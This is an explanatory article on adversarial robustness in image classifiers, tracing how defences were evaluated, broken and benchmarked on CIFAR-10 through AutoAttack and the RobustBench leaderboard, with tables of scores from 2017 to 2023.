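# Adversarial robustness leaderboards as a long-run measure of progress in machine learning safety

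## What adversarial examples are and how robustness is scored

Adversarial robustness is a machine learning model's ability to keep giving the right answer when someone deliberately alters its input to make it fail. An input altered slightly in this way is called an adversarial example. In a picture, the change is often too faint to see. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, which take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Since 2017, researchers have scored classifiers by how often they stay correct under such changes. The main test has barely changed in that time, and the scores form one of the longest records of progress on a safety problem in machine learning.

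The term "adversarial example" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They expected a good classifier to ignore tiny changes to a photograph, because such changes cannot turn one kind of object into another. They took a picture, picked a wrong label, and searched for the smallest change that would make the network return that label. The search succeeded on every sample they tried, for every network they studied. In one demonstration, the AlexNet classifier correctly labelled every photograph in a randomly chosen set, but labelled the altered versions "ostrich".

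How much a change to an image affects a classifier depends on more than the size of the change. When Szegedy and colleagues added heavy random noise to handwritten digits, the digits became hardly readable, yet a classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as strong reduced accuracy to zero. Many of the adversarial images also fooled other networks, including some trained on entirely different images, which makes it hard to attribute the failures to a single training run.

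Most introductions to adversarial examples reproduce a picture of a panda from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). The researchers started with a photograph that the GoogLeNet classifier labelled correctly. For each number in the image file, they calculated whether raising or lowering it would increase the network's error, then changed every number by the same small amount in that direction. The amount matched the smallest difference that an ordinary 8-bit image can store. The two pictures look the same, but the label changed from "panda" to "gibbon", according to the caption in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019).

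Their explanation of why this works is simple arithmetic. Suppose part of a network adds up its n inputs, each multiplied by a weight of average size m. If an attacker shifts every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum rises by ε × m × n. No input changes by more than ε, but the effect on the sum grows with the number of inputs, and images have a great many. There are other explanations, and researchers still argue over which is right.

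### Stating what the attacker may do

A claim that a classifier is "robust" means little unless it specifies what the classifier is robust to. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) ask that every proposed defence come with a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and may change. Without one, a critic can break any defence by altering the image enough, and a defender can dismiss any successful attack as out of scope. Carlini and colleagues add that an attack that exceeds the stated limits may be informative but does not refute the defence.

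In the standard image test, the attacker succeeds if the model gives any wrong label. This is easier than the attacker's task in the ostrich experiment, which required a particular wrong label.

The attacker also knows everything about the model, including its weights, the numbers set during training. Researchers call this white-box access. Few real attackers would have it, but security engineers have long followed Kerckhoffs' principle, which holds that a system should stay safe even when its design is public. An attacker who has the weights can also calculate which way to change each pixel, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) points out that full access permits the strongest attacks and therefore gives the most accurate measure of a model's robustness.

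What the attacker may change is a matter of the perturbation budget, written ε. A colour image stores three numbers for each pixel (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 to 255, and there are two common ways to limit changes to them:

- The ℓ∞ budget caps the largest change to any single number. At 8/255, the usual setting, each number may move up or down by at most 8 steps, about 3% of the range. All of them may move at once.
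- The ℓ2 budget caps the straight-line distance between the two images: square every change, add the squares, take the root. The usual limit for small images is 0.5, with the pixel scale rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

The two limits allow different attacks. A test image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 numbers. Under the ℓ2 limit, an attacker could change every number by a little over 2 steps, or change a single number by half its full range. The ℓ∞ limit rules out such a large change to one number but allows far more change when it is spread faintly across the image.

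### The test images

The main dataset used for testing is CIFAR-10, which Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton put together at the University of Toronto. According to Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, it contains 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each image belongs to one of ten classes (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship or truck), and the test images include exactly 1,000 from each class. The dataset was not designed for testing robustness to attacks. According to the UCI Machine Learning Repository, it dates from 2009 and was first intended for evaluating models that generate images.

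CIFAR-100 is a related dataset with 100 classes. ImageNet is much larger. The version researchers use for these tests has 1,000 classes, 1.28 million training images and 50,000 test images, according to *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022). Its photographs are also bigger and more detailed. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set the budgets that most later papers follow: 8/255 (ℓ∞) and 0.5 (ℓ2) for both CIFAR sets, and 4/255 (ℓ∞) for ImageNet. A score is meaningful only alongside its test set and budget, so an ImageNet score at 4/255 is a poor guide to robustness on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. A robustness score with no further label nearly always refers to CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ 8/255.

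### From single images to a score

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model classifies correctly. Robustness needs a stricter count. Write f for the classifier, xᵢ for a test image, yᵢ for its correct label, n for the number of test images and δ for a change to the image. Then:

true robust accuracy = (1/n) × the number of images i for which f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

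An image counts toward robust accuracy only if the model classifies it correctly under every permitted change, however contrived. Making no change is also permitted, so an image that the model already gets wrong does not count, and robust accuracy can never exceed clean accuracy.

Nobody can compute this number directly for a network of useful size. Even if the attacker may only use whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image has up to 17 permitted values, so the number of possible altered images has nearly 3,800 digits. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means that no efficient method for it is known. Researchers therefore look for upper and lower bounds on the true figure.

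Robust accuracy, as papers publish it, is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried. If an attack finds one permitted change that causes an error, the model is not robust on that image, and anyone can check the result by running the model. If the attack finds no such change, the image may be safe, or the attack may have been too weak. The published figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and it can fall long after publication with no change to the model. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of these scores, lists one model from 2021 that scored 71.28% under the standard attacks and 64.20% after an evaluator added a further attack, built with the help of a related model.

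A proof closes in from below. A program called a verifier reasons about all permitted changes at once and tries to show that the correct label wins in every case. When it succeeds, no future attack within the budget can succeed on that image. When it fails, the image may still be safe, because the verifier may have run out of time or used estimates too coarse to settle the matter. The share of images with a completed proof is the certified accuracy, and it is a lower bound. (One family of methods, randomized smoothing, gives proofs that hold up to a small stated probability of error.) The four quantities always stand in the same order:

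certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ robust accuracy under attack ≤ clean accuracy

The top CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench in April 2026 comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). It correctly labels 9,368 of 10,000 unaltered test images. After AutoAttack, the fixed set of four attacks that RobustBench runs on every entry, it still labels 7,371 correctly. Of the other 2,629, it mislabeled 632 before the attack and 1,997 only after it. Its true robust accuracy is therefore at most 73.71%. The number of images proven robust is also at most 7,371, but the leaderboard doesn't report that number for this model.

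How much smaller it might be depends heavily on the training. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, report all three figures for two networks with the same architecture. They trained the first, the "teacher", on attacked images, a method called adversarial training. They trained the second, the "student", to imitate the teacher and to be easy to verify. The table compares these figures with those for the top entry and an ordinary classifier with no defence.

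| Model (CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255) | Correct when clean, per 10,000 | Correct after AutoAttack | Proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, RobustBench | 9,478 | 0 | 0 |
| Top entry, Bartoldson and colleagues | 9,368 | 7,371 | none listed |
| Teacher, Melis and colleagues | 7,355 | 4,199 | about 0 |
| Student, Melis and colleagues | 5,369 | 3,669 | 3,584 |

The ordinary classifier is the most accurate of the four on clean images, but it gets every image wrong under attack. Random guessing among ten classes would get about 1,000 right. We can fill in the classifier's zero in the last column without running a verifier, because an image can't be proven robust if an attack on it has already succeeded.

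The two bounds put the student's true count between 3,584 and 3,669, and the teacher's between about 0 and 4,199. Melis and colleagues give "about 0" as a rough figure because the verifier could not settle any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds. That figure is not evidence that the teacher is fragile. The student's robustness is known more precisely, but the student classifies almost 2,000 fewer clean images correctly than the teacher does.

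### Why researchers chose so small a problem

A real attacker need not keep to this test's limit of 8 steps per number, and could rotate the photograph, recolour it or swap it for another. Carlini and colleagues concede that the threat model is "highly limited" and does not match real threats well. They defend it on the grounds that an attacker with more freedom can still make small changes, so a model that fails against small changes will almost certainly fail against the freer attacker too. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary for security, but not sufficient.

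The argument holds only if a change within the budget leaves the picture showing the same thing. It usually does, but Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the 2,629 images their model failed on to be invalid, meaning the altered picture no longer showed its original class to a human viewer. A score of 100% is therefore probably the wrong target, even for a perfect classifier.

Researchers gave up realism in exchange for exactness. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, note that the early image work clearly defined the attacker's goal, the limit on the attacker, and the measure of success, which was accuracy on a test set. A sceptic can check a claimed break by comparing the two images, confirming that no pixel value changed by more than the limit, and running the model. Nobody has to judge whether the output was harmful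 or the attack realistic. Small images also keep the amount of computation manageable. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, a step of adversarial training, in its common form, takes about nine times as much compute as an ordinary training step.

Adversarial testing is useful even where no attacker exists. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but a deliberate search may well find it. An adversarial score in this sense measures worst-case performance, which average accuracy does not capture.

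The CIFAR-10 record is therefore of interest beyond image classification, and it raises two questions. The first is how tractable robustness has turned out to be. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% in about six years, and calls the result impressive but "still far from satisfactory". Clean accuracy on the same images is close to 100%. This is slow progress for a task with ten classes of tiny images, fixed rules and a precisely specified attacker. It matters whether the cause is the problem itself, the methods, the amount of effort or the way the test is scored.

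It is unclear whether alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to act as their developers and users intend, could be measured this way. It has no comparable score with a fixed attacker and a long history. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs* calls for simpler and more measurable objectives. Rando and colleagues are less hopeful, because "harmful" has no formal definition for a language model and no natural budget limits what a person may type. A usable alignment score would need substitutes for both the definition and the budget.

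## 2014 to 2020: failed defences and the building of a common test

In early 2018, thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each pixel value into a string of ones and zeros, had a claimed score of 80% on CIFAR-10 at almost exactly the standard budget of 8/255. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked it with a method built for it and the score fell to 30%, which showed that the 80% was a measurement error. A chart of progress based on the scores researchers claimed for their own defences would include that 80%, and would therefore show robustness declining by April 2026, when the best score on RobustBench was 73.71%.

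Errors of this kind are the main reason the early claims cannot be used to draw a trend line. The claims also lack a common unit. In *Reflecting on “Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks”*, Carlini (2022) recalls that some early papers never defined what they meant by a "close" image, and that papers often presented a new method without comparing it with older ones. Nine defences from a single conference in 2018 used three different test sets and two ways of measuring a change, so even their corrected scores cannot be compared directly.

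### Gradient masking, step by step

Most strong attacks on neural networks follow a gradient. A network's loss is a number that measures how wrong its answer is. The gradient of the loss lists, for each number in the image, how fast the loss would rise if that number went up slightly. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the most popular attack, repeats one small step many times:

x ← P( x + α · sign(∇L(x, y)) )

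Here y is the correct label, L is the loss and α is the step size. P moves any pixel value outside the budget back to the budget's edge. The panda attack was a single step of this kind.

PGD depends on an informative gradient. If a defence makes the gradient zero, random or misleading, PGD stops moving or moves in unhelpful directions. The evaluator then counts the image as robust, even though an adversarial example may exist well within the perturbation budget. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) named this effect gradient masking.

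Defensive distillation, a defence that looked very promising in 2016, shows exactly how it happens. A network first produces a raw score z for each class, then converts the scores into probabilities. The defence adds a "temperature" T to the conversion:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

The defender trains a network with T set to, say, 100, and records the probabilities it gives for every training image. A second network of the same shape then learns to reproduce those probabilities at T = 100. The defender sets T back to 1 when the second network is put into use.

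In its inventors' tests, defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016) explained why in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*. Training divides every raw score by 100, so the distilled network learns to make its scores about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner found that the combined size of the scores averaged 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. When the defender removes the division after training, the network applies the exponentials to these larger scores.

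Take an image whose correct class leads the runner-up by 5 points in an ordinary network. The runner-up's probability is about e⁻⁵, or 0.7%. Multiply the scores by 100 and the lead becomes 500 points. The probability is now e⁻⁵⁰⁰, which has more than 200 zeros after the decimal point, and 32-bit arithmetic rounds it to exactly zero. The gradient of the usual loss, called cross-entropy, is

∇L = (p_y − 1) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇zᵢ

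When p_y rounds to 1 and every other probability rounds to 0, each term of the gradient is zero, so the attack has no direction to move in and stops. But multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which one is largest, so the same adversarial examples still fool the model.

In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) made three minor changes to a standard attack, including shrinking the scores again before computing the gradient, and succeeded on 96.4% of images of handwritten digits. Their later attacks, which work from the raw scores, succeeded on every image. In the inventors' experiment with the temperature, the old attack's success rate had fallen from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100, as if the defence were growing stronger. When Carlini and Wagner repeated the experiment with their new attack, the temperature had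 no effect on how large a change the attacker needed.

An attacker can also avoid using the masked gradients. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* describes training a substitute network to imitate the defended one, attacking the substitute, and trying the resulting images on the original. In one test, the defender had trained a digit classifier to resist only very small changes. Attacks computed directly on this classifier fooled it 10% of the time, while attacks computed on the substitute fooled it 39% of the time. An attacker with full access should never do worse than one without it, so a gap in this direction strongly suggests that the gradients are misleading.

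### Ten detectors, nine defences and thirteen more

Some researchers gave up on labelling adversarial images correctly and tried to detect and reject them. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers. Against an attacker unaware of the detector, six did much worse than their designers had believed. An attacker who knew about the detector beat all ten. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images such as digits.

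One of the ten detectors caught 98.5% of adversarial digits when the attacker ignored it. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and the detector as one system. They succeeded every time, and the average change to the image grew by only 10%. On CIFAR-10, the same detector was useless even against attackers who ignored it, because catching 70% of attacks meant also rejecting 40% of ordinary images. These detectors looked for traits specific to particular attacks, and an attacker could avoid those traits.

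In 2018 Athalye and colleagues examined every defence at that year's ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, that claimed robustness against a fully informed attacker without offering a proof. There were nine. Seven of them depended on gradient masking, which came from three sources:

- **Steps with no slope.** With ten levels, thermometer encoding turns the value 0.66 into 1111110000. A slight nudge usually leaves the string unchanged, so the gradient is zero. Athalye and colleagues ran the network normally but replaced the encoding with a smooth ramp when they calculated the gradient. They named this trick Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation, or BPDA.
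- **Randomness.** One defence resized and padded each image at random before classifying it. A single gradient then reflects a single random draw. Its designers had dismissed an attack over many draws as computationally "impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over many draws, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.
- **Very long calculations.** PixelDefend cleaned each image with a generative model before classifying it. A gradient traced back through so many steps shrinks to nothing or explodes. With BPDA the attackers could skip the trace, and accuracy dropped from the published 46% to 9%.

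"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" (2018) completely broke six of the seven defences that relied on obfuscated gradients and partly broke the seventh. The two other defences it tested held up, and both were forms of adversarial training. One, by Madry and colleagues, kept 47% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. The other had claimed far less robustness to begin with.

Athalye and colleagues also listed symptoms for evaluators to check. A larger budget should always help the attacker, and an unlimited one should bring accuracy to zero. A multi-step attack should beat a one-step attack, and random guessing should not find adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss. Above all, they asked for adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of how it works.

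Researchers took up the advice. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) found in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the share of defence papers with an adaptive attack rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. They picked thirteen recent defences from the three main machine learning conferences and broke all of them. They chose papers that illustrated different ideas, so the result does not estimate the failure rate for the whole field, but they fixed the list before attacking and reported every case.

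One of the thirteen defences, k-Winners-Take-All, masked gradients on purpose. It keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image changes which signals survive, so the loss jumps between flat levels, and the gradient at any point can't be used to predict the loss beyond the next jump. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack for a version with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it in 100 steps, at each step averaging the gradient over 20,000 random shifts of the image to smooth out the jumps. Accuracy fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves by itself.

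Another defence relied on so much randomness that it mislabelled the same unaltered image 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could succeed by submitting the image repeatedly.

None of these breaks needed a new technique. Tramèr and colleagues blamed the original testing, in which many researchers had reused an adaptive attack designed for an earlier defence without fitting it to their own. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences, and they concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

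Carlini expected to answer the title question of *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020) with "undeniably", but the new defences failed in the same way as the old ones, including some whose authors argued at length that they were not masking gradients. Carlini gives three causes. First, good evaluation is hard. Second, each big conference received between fifty and a hundred defence papers, too many for the few qualified reviewers. Third, authors who break their own defence after six months of work have nothing to publish. A test run by someone else could address this last cause, which more advice could do little about.

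### AutoAttack

A month after Tramèr and colleagues' paper, Croce and Hein (2020) published AutoAttack, a test that runs without any human choices, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail. Croce and Hein proposed it as a minimum test for every new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

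Two of the four are versions of PGD that adjust the step size automatically. In ordinary PGD the evaluator picks one fixed step size, and a poor choice can make a weak model look strong. Auto-PGD starts with steps twice as large as the budget, so that it can cross the whole permitted region, and checks progress at fixed points (such as after 22, 41 and 57 of 100 steps). It halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it restarts from the best image found so far.

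The two versions differ in the loss they try to raise. One uses cross-entropy, with the weakness that defensive distillation exploited. For the other, Croce and Hein devised the Difference of Logits Ratio:

DLR = − (z_y − largest other score) / (largest score − third-largest score)

If a network multiplies all its scores by 100, the factor appears in both the numerator and the denominator and cancels, so inflated scores no longer hide the gradient. One 2019 model had a clean accuracy of 81.30%. The cross-entropy version of the attack lowered it only to 79.67%, while the DLR version lowered it to 41.16%. In AutoAttack, the DLR version targets one wrong class at a time, trying the nine that the model rates most likely after the correct one.

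The third attack, FAB, searches for the smallest change that alters the model's predicted label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so masked gradients do not impede it. It makes up to 5,000 queries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 published models without randomness. It gave a lower score than the original paper for 48 of them, and for the last it came within 0.03 points. In 13 cases the score dropped by more than 10 points, and in 8 of those by more than 30. The order of the defences changed as well, as some of their results for CIFAR-10 show:

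| Defence (ℓ∞ 8/255) | Published score | AutoAttack score |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial interpolation training, 2019 | 68.7% | 36.45% |
| Adversarial training with extra unlabelled images, 2019 | 62.5% | 59.53% |
| Feature scattering, 2019 | 60.6% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial training of Madry and colleagues, 2018 | 47.04% | 44.04% |
| Restricted hidden space, 2019 | 32.32% | 0.28% |

Adversarial interpolation scored more than 20 points higher than Madry and colleagues' method in the papers' reported results, but almost 8 points lower when both were tested against the same attack. A researcher relying on the published results in 2019 would have had good reason to build on the weaker method.

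### What RobustBench admits

RobustBench grew out of AutoAttack's leaderboard. Earlier attempts at a shared record had problems. According to Croce and colleagues, the site RobustML collected claims of robustness and relied on volunteers to test them with attacks, but too few did. The DEEPSEC benchmark averaged results over attacks, although a real attacker would use whichever works best. Two competitions in 2017 and 2018 had closing dates, so they recorded only the best defences at the time.

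If adaptive attacks cannot be automated, a standard test will sometimes be wrong. RobustBench's answer is to turn away the models on which it would most often be wrong. An entry must satisfy three conditions:

- Its gradients must in general not be zero.
- It must give the same output every time for the same image. With a random classifier, even the definition of robust accuracy changes, because a label can vary from one run to the next.
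- It must not run an optimisation loop while classifying, such as a search for a cleaner version of the image. Tracing a gradient through such a loop is very difficult or extremely expensive.

These conditions correspond closely to the three sources of masking that Athalye and colleagues had found. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions may bias the leaderboard. A randomised defence that worked, for example, could not appear on it. They preferred reliable scores for some defences to unreliable scores for all, and said they would relax the conditions once someone had a dependable test for the excluded kinds.

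Entrants must also publish a paper and hand over the trained model, so that the organisers can run AutoAttack themselves rather than rely on the entrants, who have the most to lose from a poor result. An entry can appear temporarily without the model, marked as unverified.

A defence that meets the conditions can still mask its gradients, so AutoAttack includes a check. Square Attack, which works without gradients, should lower the score very little once the gradient attacks have finished. If it lowers the score by more than 0.2 points, AutoAttack warns that the evaluation may be unreliable. Anyone may then submit an adaptive attack. RobustBench lists the lowest score from any accepted evaluation in a separate column, "best known robust accuracy", and ranks the entries by it.

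### The corrections at work

The organisers designed the flag after seeing what happened with k-Winners-Take-All, whose designers had reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. FAB found no adversarial examples, the better of the two gradient attacks reduced accuracy to 32.34%, and Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reduced it to 20.44%. The four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. Because Square Attack had done best, the organisers ran it again with 30 random starts instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40%. Tramèr and colleagues' figure of 0.16% is for a different network with the same defence.

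The correction mattered more for the 2021 model whose score fell from 71.28% to 64.20%, a neural ODE. Its designers had taken a model already on the leaderboard and attached a block that computes its output by solving a differential equation. The evaluator who corrected the score computed adversarial images on the original model, without the block, and tried them on the complete defence. Without this correction, the entry would have led the leaderboard until 2024, and the record would have shown a jump in 2021 followed by three years without improvement.

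MeanSparse, from 2024, is likewise an addition to a finished model. It thins out the signals inside the network, and the evaluation that corrected it combined Auto-PGD with BPDA, the trick from 2018. The figures that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-10 and RobustBench for CIFAR-100 allow a comparison with the underlying models:

| Addition | Underlying model | With addition, AutoAttack | With addition, best known |
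|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE block, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| MeanSparse on the 2024 leader, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| MeanSparse on a 2023 model, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| MeanSparse, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

In all four cases the addition seemed to make the model more robust, but the corrected score is lower than that of the model without it. The flag appeared on the neural ODE entry but not on any of the MeanSparse entries, so it is only a partial safeguard in these cases.

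Results for ordinary models have changed much less. AutoAttack targets nine wrong classes, which is all of them in CIFAR-10 but only nine of 99 in CIFAR-100. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) choose the nine more carefully. For each candidate class, they divide the gap between its score and the top score by how fast that gap closes as the image changes. This estimates how much the image must change before the model picks that class. A class with a low score can be the easiest target, and in one ImageNet example the attack succeeded with the class the model had ranked 52nd.

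MALT needs about a fifth of AutoAttack's computation. In the paper's experiments, it broke every image that AutoAttack broke, and some others. But it lowered the leading CIFAR-100 model's robust accuracy only from 42.67% to 42.66%, a difference of one image in 10,000. This is good evidence that better targeting would break few additional images on that model. A quite different attack might still break more, since MALT relies on Auto-PGD once it has chosen its targets.

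### Defences tuned to the test

Because AutoAttack is fixed and public, researchers can run it on every variant of a defence and keep the one with the highest score. Some variants will score well because they are more robust, and others because they happen to defeat its four attacks. This selection can inflate results even without cheating.

RobustBench's organisers, Croce and colleagues, reply in the questions and answers that accompany their code that one can estimate robustness accurately "mostly without adaptive attacks", which are slow and differ from one evaluator to the next. For the remaining cases, they invite outsiders to submit attacks and record the results. They also promise to replace AutoAttack if another automatic test is consistently stronger and needs a similar amount of computation.

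The CIFAR-10 leaderboard of April 2026 gives some idea of how well this works. Of its 99 rows, 16 have a best known score below their AutoAttack score. In 12 of these, the defence's own developers found the lower score by running an additional or stronger attack, and the difference is at most 0.4 points. The other four (k-Winners-Take-All, the neural ODE and the two MeanSparse entries) lost between 2.2 and 11.1 points. All four contain an unusual component that can interfere with gradients.

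The organisers seem to be right that the standard test is close to the best anyone can do on ordinary networks, but Tramèr and colleagues' warning still applies to networks with unusual parts. The other 83 rows are harder to interpret because the leaderboard does not record whether an adaptive attack failed or nobody tried one. RobustML's shortage of volunteers suggests that many were never tested this way.

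### Scores assigned after the fact

RobustBench opened in October 2020, so its organisers scored every earlier model retrospectively, attacking models from 2018 and 2019 with the tools of 2020. These scores are more trustworthy than those originally published, and they put old and new models on the same scale. Such retesting is possible only because trained networks and test images do not change over time.

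The early part of the record is an incomplete reconstruction. Croce and Hein asked authors for their original models and retrained some from published code, but several authors never replied or could not supply a model. The reliability check is also incomplete. The flag is "Unknown" in 32 of the 99 rows, nearly all of them for work from 2020 or before. One of these rows is for Madry and colleagues' model, the starting point of the record. Its score is probably still sound, because researchers have attacked the model for years and the three best attacks on its own public leaderboard came within 0.07 points of one another.

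The retrospective scores also mean that nobody watched the curve rise between 2017 and 2020. A reader in 2019 would have seen a top claim of 68.7%, with no way to know that the actual leader was near 59.5%. As of December 2026, the leaderboard has tracked progress as it happened for about six years and reconstructs roughly three more. Calling it a decade-long record rounds up and includes years in which the field had no agreed measurement.

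The reconstruction also leaves out most of what researchers were doing. The many defences that failed are either near the bottom of the list or missing from it, so they don't affect the curve of best scores. The curve follows the one idea that survived, adversarial training. Croce and colleagues noted in 2021 that the top entries were still variants of it.

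## 2017 to 2023: how the best CIFAR-10 score rose from 44 to 71 percent

*Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) gave adversarial training the form that most later work has kept.

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights, written θ, to make the loss small on average over the training images. Adversarial training puts an attacker inside that average:

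min_θ E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In the inner part of the formula, the attacker takes a training image x with label y and looks for the permitted change δ that raises the loss L the most. In the outer part, the trainer looks for the weights that minimize the average (E) of this worst-case loss over the training images.

Nobody can solve the attacker's half of the problem exactly, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with PGD. For each CIFAR-10 image, the attack started at a random point within the budget of 8 and took seven steps of size 2. They then adjusted the weights to lower the loss on the resulting images and attacked the next batch using the new weights.

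PGD is the reason this training takes so much computation. Each step needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to get the gradient. With seven steps, each weight update takes eight pairs of passes, including one for the update itself, while ordinary training takes one. With ten steps, a common choice in later work, it takes eleven. Fewer steps would take less computation, but Gowal, Qin and colleagues (2020) warn in *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* that using fewer than seven often produces a model with masked gradients unless researchers take special care.

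In 2017 it was not obvious that the method would work, because PGD might have stopped at a poor solution and left much worse changes undiscovered. Mądry and colleagues checked by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around a single test image, and repeated this for several images. The runs ended at different altered images but with nearly the same loss. They conjectured that no other attack using gradients would do much better, and this has held up fairly well for their own model. They reported 45.8% robust accuracy under 20 steps of PGD, and AutoAttack later gave 44.04%. (The 47.04% often listed as the model's published score matches a later team's test with smaller steps.)

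The method also needs a strong attack and a large network. When Mądry and colleagues trained networks on the one-step attack from the panda picture, the networks fitted the narrow range of images it produced and had no robustness to PGD. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label, although the same networks could learn the task from ordinary images.

### TRADES and its parameter β

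Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, divided a model's errors under attack into two parts:

robust error = clean error + boundary error

Clean errors are images the model gets wrong without any attack. Boundary errors are images it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where its answer changes.

Their toy example shows how clean accuracy and robustness can conflict. Points lie on a line from 0 to 1, and the correct label alternates in stripes of width ε. A classifier that follows the stripes makes no clean errors, but every point is within ε of a border, so an attacker can always cause an error. A classifier that gives every point the same label is wrong half the time, with or without an attack.

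Their training method, TRADES, has a separate term for each kind of error:

loss = CE(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} KL(f(x + δ), f(x))

CE is the cross-entropy loss on the unaltered image, which is low when the model gives the correct label a high probability. KL (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how far the model's probabilities move under attack. The parameter β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ, sets how much that movement counts. They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 with a range of values:

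| β | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increases robustness by 18 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4. Raising it from 1 to 5 adds only 6 more points of robustness and lowers clean accuracy by another 5.

With β = 6 and a larger network, TRADES reached 53.08% on RobustBench, 9 points above Mądry and colleagues' model. The new loss seems to explain little of that gain. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same network with each loss under the same settings, it reached 50.80% with the original loss and 51.91% with TRADES. The 2017 loss with 2020 training settings therefore gains almost 7 points over the 2017 model. One of those settings was early stopping, which keeps the weights from the point in training when robust accuracy on held-out images was highest. Rice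 and colleagues had argued earlier in 2020 that early stopping alone brings the original method level with TRADES, though Gowal and colleagues still found TRADES about a point better.

### Ten records

The table lists the RobustBench models that raised the best known robust accuracy, ordered by paper date. "Outside" images are photographs from other collections.

| Date | Main change | Added images | Clean accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
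|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2017 | Adversarial training | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| January 2019 | TRADES | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Pre-training on ImageNet | outside, labelled | 87.11% | 54.92% |
| May 2019 | Unlabelled photographs | 500,000 outside | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | Perturbing the weights as well as the images | outside | 88.25% | 60.04% |
| October 2020 | Wider network | outside | 87.67% | 60.65% |
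| October 2020 | Much larger network, several small changes | 500,000 outside | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| March 2021 | Mixing patches of different images | 500,000 outside | 92.23% | 66.56% |
| 2023 | Better image generator | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2023 | Redesigned architecture | 50 million synthetic | 93.27% | 71.07% |

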